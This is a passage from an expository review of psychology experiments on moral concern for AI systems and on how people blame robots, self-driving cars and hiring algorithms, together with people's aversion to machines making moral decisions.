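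One of those four was the Tesla, so some people may have been thinking of the owner's property. Ladak and colleagues checked for this and consider it unlikely, though they admit that two questions cannot fully separate concern for a machine from concern for its owner. Many participants were also unfamiliar with several of the systems. A picture and two sentences may not convey what someone who has talked to Replika every evening for a year sees in it.

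### What besides feeling earns protection

The river's ratings fit poorly with the view that perceived experience earns moral standing. Participants gave the river almost no experience or agency, yet they rated it well above every AI system as a moral patient. A defender of the view could plausibly reply that participants were thinking of the fish and the villages downstream, but participants rated how much moral concern the river itself deserved.

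Sytsma and Machery (2012) argued that agency is a second, independent source of moral standing, and found that people thought it more wrong to harm more intelligent extraterrestrials. Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) argued for another source, harmfulness, meaning a being's disposition to hurt others. On their view, people may care less about what happens to a venomous snake than to a harmless one, even if they think both feel as much.

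Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, tested eleven features that might affect people's moral concern for AIs. Each of 1,163 people in the US saw 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and judged which AI in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven of the eleven features, with the level of each assigned at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature changes people's choices when the others vary freely.

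Acting on moral judgments had the largest effect. People were 24 percentage points more likely to choose to protect an AI that did so "to a great extent" than one that did not do so at all. Expressing emotions added 22 points, recognizing emotions 18, cooperating with humans 18 and having a humanlike body 16. Trying to avoid damage, perhaps the listed feature closest to a sign of pain, added 12.

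Intelligence added only 8 points, but this is weaker evidence against Sytsma and Machery than it seems, because the lowest level of intelligence was "somewhat", while the other graded features started at "not at all". Over the same step, from "somewhat" to "a great extent", moral judgment and emotion expression added about 12 points each, and cooperation and emotion recognition a little under 8. By that measure, intelligence ranks third among the graded features.

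The result for emotion expression supports the original theory only if participants took the expression as a sign of feeling. The researchers had deliberately described behavior instead of inner states because some people think machines cannot have feelings. The result for moral judgment is harder to explain by experience. It is also hard to reconcile with moral typecasting, according to which people should be less protective of a being they see as a moral agent. Piazza's proposal fits this result better. Ladak, Harris and Anthis suggest that because AIs often seem threatening, people may give the most moral consideration only to those with good intentions.

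Another explanation is that people care about whatever seems human. *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, a preprint of the experiment, contrasts this "humanness" account with the mind-perception account. A conscience, an emotional life and a human body are all humanlike, so the results fit the humanness account well, but they don't rule out that people value those features for separate reasons.

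### Whether seeing a mind leads to concern or the reverse

In 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released videos of its robot dog Spot being kicked. In *I saw it on YouTube*, Küster and colleagues describe the outrage that followed. One viewer demanded to know what the robots had ever done to the company, and another felt sorry for Spot because it looked so much like a dog. In the 2025 survey, people rated Spot's capacity for experience about as low as a vacuum cleaner's, but rated it higher as a moral patient than most of the other AI systems. Viewers may have objected to the kicks without believing that Spot could feel them.

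Even when perceived experience and moral concern go together, the correlation doesn't show which causes the other. Waytz and colleagues left this question open about cows in 2010. Something else, such as a robot puppy's big eyes, might also cause both. Only experiments can separate these possibilities.

Some experiments support the theory's assumption that perceiving a mind leads to moral concern. Ladak, Harris and Anthis cite one by Lee and colleagues in which people granted robots more moral consideration after reading that the robots could feel, but not after reading that they could think and reflect. Because the researchers controlled the descriptions, the belief that a robot could feel seems to have caused the added concern, at least in that experiment.

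Other experiments show an effect in the opposite direction. In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) varied what happened to a being and then measured how much mind people attributed to it. *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the stories they used. In one, a nurse deliberately unplugged the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. In another, a researcher stabbed a "highly complex social robot" named George with a scalpel. Participants attributed more mind to the patient, the robot and a corpse when someone had harmed them on purpose.

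Dyadic completion offers an explanation, since the robot is the only candidate for the role of sufferer. But the participants also attributed planning and self-control to the victims. A being doesn't need these abilities to feel pain, and according to typecasting, people tend to deny them to victims.

Ward summed up the findings by saying that "minds don't create morality, morality creates minds." The second half is well supported, since the experiments show that harm can make people see a mind. The first half goes too far, because the experiments don't show that people ignore the minds they already see when deciding what to protect, and the experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests otherwise.

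In the fifth experiment, participants who read that a boss had abused Sharon, a fully conscious woman, attributed less mind to her, including less ability to feel pain, than participants who read that the boss had behaved normally. Ward and colleagues conclude that harm makes people see more mind in beings that seem to have little and less in those that have plenty. Swiderska and Küster's 2018 study, *Avatars in Pain*, fits only the first half of that rule. People saw more mind in both robotic and humanlike avatars when the pictures showed them with a facial wound.

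The same two researchers later made the robot the attacker. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) reports three experiments in which a caregiver robot either hurt an elderly man or did something less hostile. In the first, 125 people read that the robot had either attacked the man or failed to support him when he tripped. They attributed less agency and consciousness to the robot when it attacked. This is weak evidence about intentional harm, however, because participants rated the attack as hardly more intentional than the failure to help.

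The 112 participants in the second experiment, which used pictures, did see the attack as deliberate. On a seven-point scale, they rated the experience of a robot swinging a club at 2.7, that of a robot reaching out to catch the man at 3.4, and that of a robot doing nothing at 2.4. Typecasting predicts that people will see less experience in both attacker and rescuer than in the idle robot, but participants saw more in the rescuer and no significant difference in the attacker. In the third experiment, which used animations, people again saw less mind in harmful agents than in helpful ones. They also thought the man suffered less when shown with a robot than with another human, so the attacker's apparent mind may affect how much pain people see in the victim.

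## Experiments on who is blamed when a machine does harm

In an essay for Slate (2014), Waytz asked who is to blame when a person and an autonomous machine work together and something goes wrong. In *Holding Robots Responsible* (2019), Bigman, Waytz and two colleagues predicted how people would answer. They think people debate the ethics of drones and self-driving cars, but not of tractors or blenders, because drones and self-driving cars can act on their own. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can work for long periods in a changing environment without outside control. Other people probably judge a robot's autonomy by the mental abilities it seems to have, such as planning ahead.

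The 2019 paper draws on research into how people judge one another to suggest five things that should make people hold a robot more responsible. It contains no new experiments.

### Five predictions about a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot carrying groceries along a sidewalk runs into a pedestrian, who falls and breaks a wrist.

People are likely to blame the robot more if it seems to have been aware of the situation. They don't hold a young child responsible for shooting someone if the child has no idea that guns are dangerous. The robot can't appreciate how much a broken wrist hurts, but it may be able to tell a pedestrian from a trash can, and Bigman and colleagues think people already credit machines with this limited understanding. People are therefore likely to blame the robot more if it recognized the pedestrian than if it mistook the pedestrian for a trash can.

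Intention should also affect how responsible the robot seems. Bigman and colleagues use the word to mean only believing that an action will have a certain outcome, and they doubt that people will see robots as wanting anything. If the robot considered waiting but squeezed past the pedestrian to arrive on time, it should seem more responsible than if one of its wheels had slipped.

Free will here means the apparent ability to have done otherwise. Predictable behavior makes a robot seem less free, so people would probably put little blame on a robot that follows a route its programmers fixed in advance, and more on one that learned to steer with a neural network in ways its engineers can't explain. A robot would therefore attract more of the blame when the company that made it understands it less.

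A humanlike face, voice or body should also make people blame a robot more, because it makes the robot seem to have more of a mind. If so, the company could make its robot seem more responsible for harm by giving it eyes and a name, without changing how it drives.

The fifth element is harm, which Bigman and colleagues label "potential harm", although their argument is mostly about damage that has already happened. They argue that such damage leads people to look for someone who intended it (dyadic completion). People should therefore see more intention in the same robot movement if the pedestrian dies than if the pedestrian breaks a wrist.

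These elements are hard to separate in an experiment, because giving the robot a face may also make it seem more aware of its surroundings and more deliberate.

### Whether machines shield their makers

Bigman and colleagues also warn that blaming a robot may mean blaming people less. They say responsibility is often zero-sum. The more of it people assign to whoever directly caused a harm, the less they assign to whoever directed it, and vice versa. A soldier may say he was just following orders, while the superior who gave them may say he didn't pull the trigger. As robots take the soldier's role, companies and governments could escape responsibility by blaming the robots. The delivery company, for instance, could say that the robot chose its own path.

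To test this, researchers need to ask people to rate separately how much they blame the robot, its programmers and its owner. If people are asked to divide 100 points of blame instead, every point for the robot has to come from someone else, so the answers will look zero-sum whatever people think. Separate ratings let people blame all three more, or all three less.

Some research on car accidents suggests that autonomy doesn't simply protect manufacturers from blame. Li and colleagues found in 2016 that people blamed a self-driving car more than an ordinary car, but that autonomy increased blame most for the manufacturer and the government. In a 2020 study by Pöllänen and colleagues, people blamed a self-driving car less than its user. Blame could still be zero-sum across everyone involved, since a self-driving car has no driver to take the usual share. But in Li's study both the manufacturer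 and the car got more blame, contrary to what one would expect from the warning.

### A crash in a driving simulator

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested how people respond to a self-driving car that seems more human. They randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars in a driving simulator. The first group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third had the same self-driving car, but it was given the name Iris, a female gender and a recorded human voice that delivered a version of the script.

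Every participant drove two courses. About six minutes into the second course, another vehicle pulled out and struck the participant's car. Waytz and colleagues designed the crash to be unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault, though one person in an ordinary car avoided it.

After the first course, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. After the crash, they rated how responsible the car, its designers and the company were, and how much each should be punished if a similar accident happened in the real world. Waytz and colleagues combined these six ratings into one blame score. The table shows trust and blame in standardized units, where zero is close to the average across all participants.

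| Car | Perceived mind (0–10) | Trust | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | −0.52 | −0.60 |
| Self-driving | 5.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Self-driving, with name, gender and voice | 7.3 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

People blamed both self-driving cars more than the ordinary one, which fits the idea that autonomy brings responsibility. But they blamed Iris 0.44 standard deviations less than the plain self-driving car. The 2019 paper cites this experiment for the claim that people see more mind, and therefore more moral responsibility, in humanlike machines. The experiment supports the claim about mind, but the comparison between the two self-driving cars goes against the claim about responsibility.

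Waytz and colleagues had predicted the lower blame. They reasoned that when someone else causes a crash, a driver who seems competent looks less at fault. By the same logic, they would have expected people to give Iris more credit for avoiding a crash. They couldn't use the simulator to test what people would think if Iris had caused the crash, because they had no way to make every participant cause the same accident. That untested case is the one that matters for the 2019 prediction.

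The ratings of the car's mind were also close to ratings of competence, and a car can seem good at planning a route without seeming much like a person. The blame score combines blame for the car with blame for the people who made it, so it cannot show whether blame moved from one to the other. General Motors, which has an interest in people trusting self-driving cars, helped fund the research.

### Outrage at a biased algorithm

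Amazon developed a program for screening job applications that penalized résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the program and said it had never used it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, including Waytz and Gray, based eight studies on this case in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022).

In a typical version, participants read that a technology company, AeonTech, hired almost no women because its screening process rated women lower than men. Some participants read that an algorithm screened the applications, and others that a human resources specialist did.

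In the first study, 230 participants (after exclusions) rated the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice than the human, at 54 out of 100 compared with 72, a difference of 0.69 standard deviations. They also thought the algorithm was more objective, though both had treated women the same way. The second study, with 770 people, measured outrage at the discrimination, which averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human (a difference of 0.42 standard deviations). When Bigman and colleagues controlled for how prejudiced the screener seemed, no significant difference in outrage remained.

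The first 240 people in the second study did not show a significant difference in outrage, so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a false positive more likely. However, the researchers registered the extension, the result remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and five other studies found the same effect, with sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest and most representative sample, about 1,500 people in the UK, so the effect in the general population may be modest.

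Ignorance about computers doesn't seem to explain the effect. It was 0.34 standard deviations among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, and larger among those who said they knew more about AI.

Another study varied the algorithm's apparent motive by varying who had programmed it. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.0 when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women well, 5.5 when participants learned nothing about them, and 5.8 when they worked for a company known for its hostility to women. Outrage at a human discriminator was also about 5.8. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation would be that motive affects outrage. But Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been reacting to the sexist company rather than to any prejudice they saw in its algorithm.

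They therefore tried changing how human the algorithm seemed, without mentioning any programmers. Of 737 people, some read that the algorithm was like a person on a hiring committee, who develops tastes and forms opinions, and others read that it was a mathematical tool. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60, but outrage was 52 in both groups. Bigman and colleagues infer that human likeness increased outrage by making the algorithm seem prejudiced, but also decreased it in some other way, perhaps by encouraging trust and forgiveness.

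Given this and the results for Iris, the prediction that people hold humanlike machines more responsible lacks clear support. The title of a 2022 paper listed by Kurt Gray Lab reports that workers are more spiteful to robot supervisors that seem more human. This is a hint in the prediction's favor, but being spiteful to a supervisor is not the same as holding it morally responsible.

### What happened to blame of the company

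Three of the studies asked what people thought of the company that used the algorithm. In one, 458 people rated their outrage at AeonTech's hiring practices before and after they learned of the discrimination. The news increased outrage less when an algorithm did the screening (41 points) than when a human did (49). But people were already angrier at the company that used an algorithm before the news (24 compared with 11), so using one did not leave the company better off. Outrage after the news was 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the human, a difference that was not statistically significant.

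In another study, 211 people judged two companies side by side, answering questions about blame, punishment and anger. They judged the company with the discriminating algorithm slightly less harshly, giving it 54 on negative judgments compared with 60 for the other company. Among participants who read about companies that hired unusually many women, the one that used an algorithm also got less praise, 42 compared with 51. A company that hands a decision to a machine may therefore get less credit as well as less blame.

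The company benefited most in a study of legal liability, in which 225 men from the US and Canada read that rejected applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination. Their agreement that the company was liable averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had screened the applicants and 67 when a human had, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. This was partly because participants read that the claim required proof of intentional prejudice, and they saw less prejudice in the algorithm. They might have judged the company equally liable in both cases under a law that considers only the effects of its hiring.

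These results give some support to the warning that machines can protect companies, but they suggest a different reason. If blame is zero-sum, the company should benefit because people blame the algorithm instead. Here people were less outraged by what the algorithm did, and in two of the three studies they also judged the company less harshly, so overall blame seems to have fallen rather than shifted to the algorithm. The studies don't settle this, because no participant rated the algorithm, its programmers and the company separately. Bigman and colleagues leave open which of these three would get the blame.

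### Aversion to machines making moral decisions

People were angrier at AeonTech for using an algorithm even before they knew it had done anything wrong. This fits earlier research on whether people want machines to make such decisions. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies. Most asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to decide.

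The aversion was strong. People rated a computer program at 2.8 and a human driver at 4.3 for life-and-death decisions while driving, and a computer at 1.8 and a human committee at 3.4 for parole decisions. Both differences were about 1.6 standard deviations, far larger than the differences in outrage at biased hiring.

Fear of bad outcomes doesn't fully account for this. In one story, a child faced paralysis after a car accident, and surgery could cure him but had a 5% chance of killing him. When the surgery failed and he died, people rated a computer's decision to operate lower than a doctor's (1.9 versus 2.8). In a later study in which he recovered, they still rated the computer's decision lower (2.7 versus 3.4). People also preferred that a human officer, rather than a computer, order a drone strike, whether the strike killed a terrorist or four children.

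Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. People rated the parole computer somewhat below the committee on agency (2.7 compared with 3.9) and far below it on experience (1.2 compared with 3.7), and both gaps statistically explained part of the aversion. People therefore seem to want whoever makes a moral decision to be able to feel, which complicates the simple pairing of agency with moral responsibility. In the survey of 14 AI systems, too, the more a system seemed able to feel, the more it seemed like a moral agent.

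However, making a machine seem more emotional barely changed people's acceptance of it. Bigman and Gray gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it say it could feel, which raised perceived experience from 1.1 to 2.0. The manipulation may have been too weak, since few listeners seem to have been convinced, or an emotional machine may have unsettled them.

Limiting the machine to giving advice worked better. Of 100 people, 64 wanted a doctor to decide about the surgery with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and only four wanted the computer to decide. Evidence of skill also helped when people compared the computer and the doctor directly. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of people chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. Among people who rated just one of the two, a higher success rate made no significant difference.

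Bigman and Gray didn't test decisions without moral stakes, so some of the aversion may be a general reluctance to let machines decide. The 2022 research found the same aversion in hiring, a less dramatic setting. People rated the acceptability of résumé screening at 57 out of 100 when an algorithm did it and 73 when a human did. But Bigman and colleagues also cite studies in which people preferred algorithms, which can seem more impartial. The Kurt Gray Lab lists a 2021 paper titled *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*. It also lists a 2025 paper that, according to its title, found that a language model rivals an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. People may well respect a machine's moral advice and still not want it to have the final word, as most of those 100 people did in 2018.

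### Waytz's public position

Waytz has argued in public that people should worry more about one another than about machines. *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans* (Cerf and Waytz, 2023) appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that August, soon after two prominent open letters about the dangers of AI. Cerf and Waytz take those dangers seriously, including existential ones, but argue that the warnings distract from the much larger part people play in the same harms. They also argue that AI should be judged on whether it does a task better than people do, not on whether it does the task perfectly.

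Cerf and Waytz cite research on 126,000 stories shared on Twitter, which found that false news spread faster than true news because of humans, not bots. They also cite war games in which senior leaders tended to launch catastrophic attacks, and managers who rejected biased algorithms in favor of people who were more biased. They agree with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. They conclude that the best protection against threats such as nuclear war and pandemics is for humans to work with AI on critical decisions.

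In the part of the essay about responsibility, they write that AI may be able to do a customer service worker's job, but a person still decides whether to eliminate that job, and "blaming technology lets people off the hook." This is close to the 2019 warning about robots as shields, though the essay is an argument about who should be held responsible and does not test whom people blame.

Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Cerf and Waytz cite a finding that human error caused 95% of security breaches, but people have also done most of the work where such errors can happen. A fair comparison would need the rates of harm for humans and machines doing the same tasks. The figures also only go up to 2023, and they become less informative as machines take over more of the work. According to the contributor note, Waytz had consulted with Google on its chatbot Bard, while the essay's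 disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest.

In *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, published in its final form in 2025, Gray and colleagues, including Waytz, start from the fact that machines are created by other agents, usually humans, to replace humans or animals. They consider both people's aversion to moral machines and their openness to them, and argue that people are fundamentally unsure whether to treat a robot as a mere device or as a full replacement for the person whose work it does.

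This uncertainty could help explain why the experiments on blame give mixed results. People who see the delivery robot as a device can blame only its makers, owners and users for the pedestrian's broken wrist, while those who see it as a replacement courier can blame the robot itself, much as they would blame a human courier.
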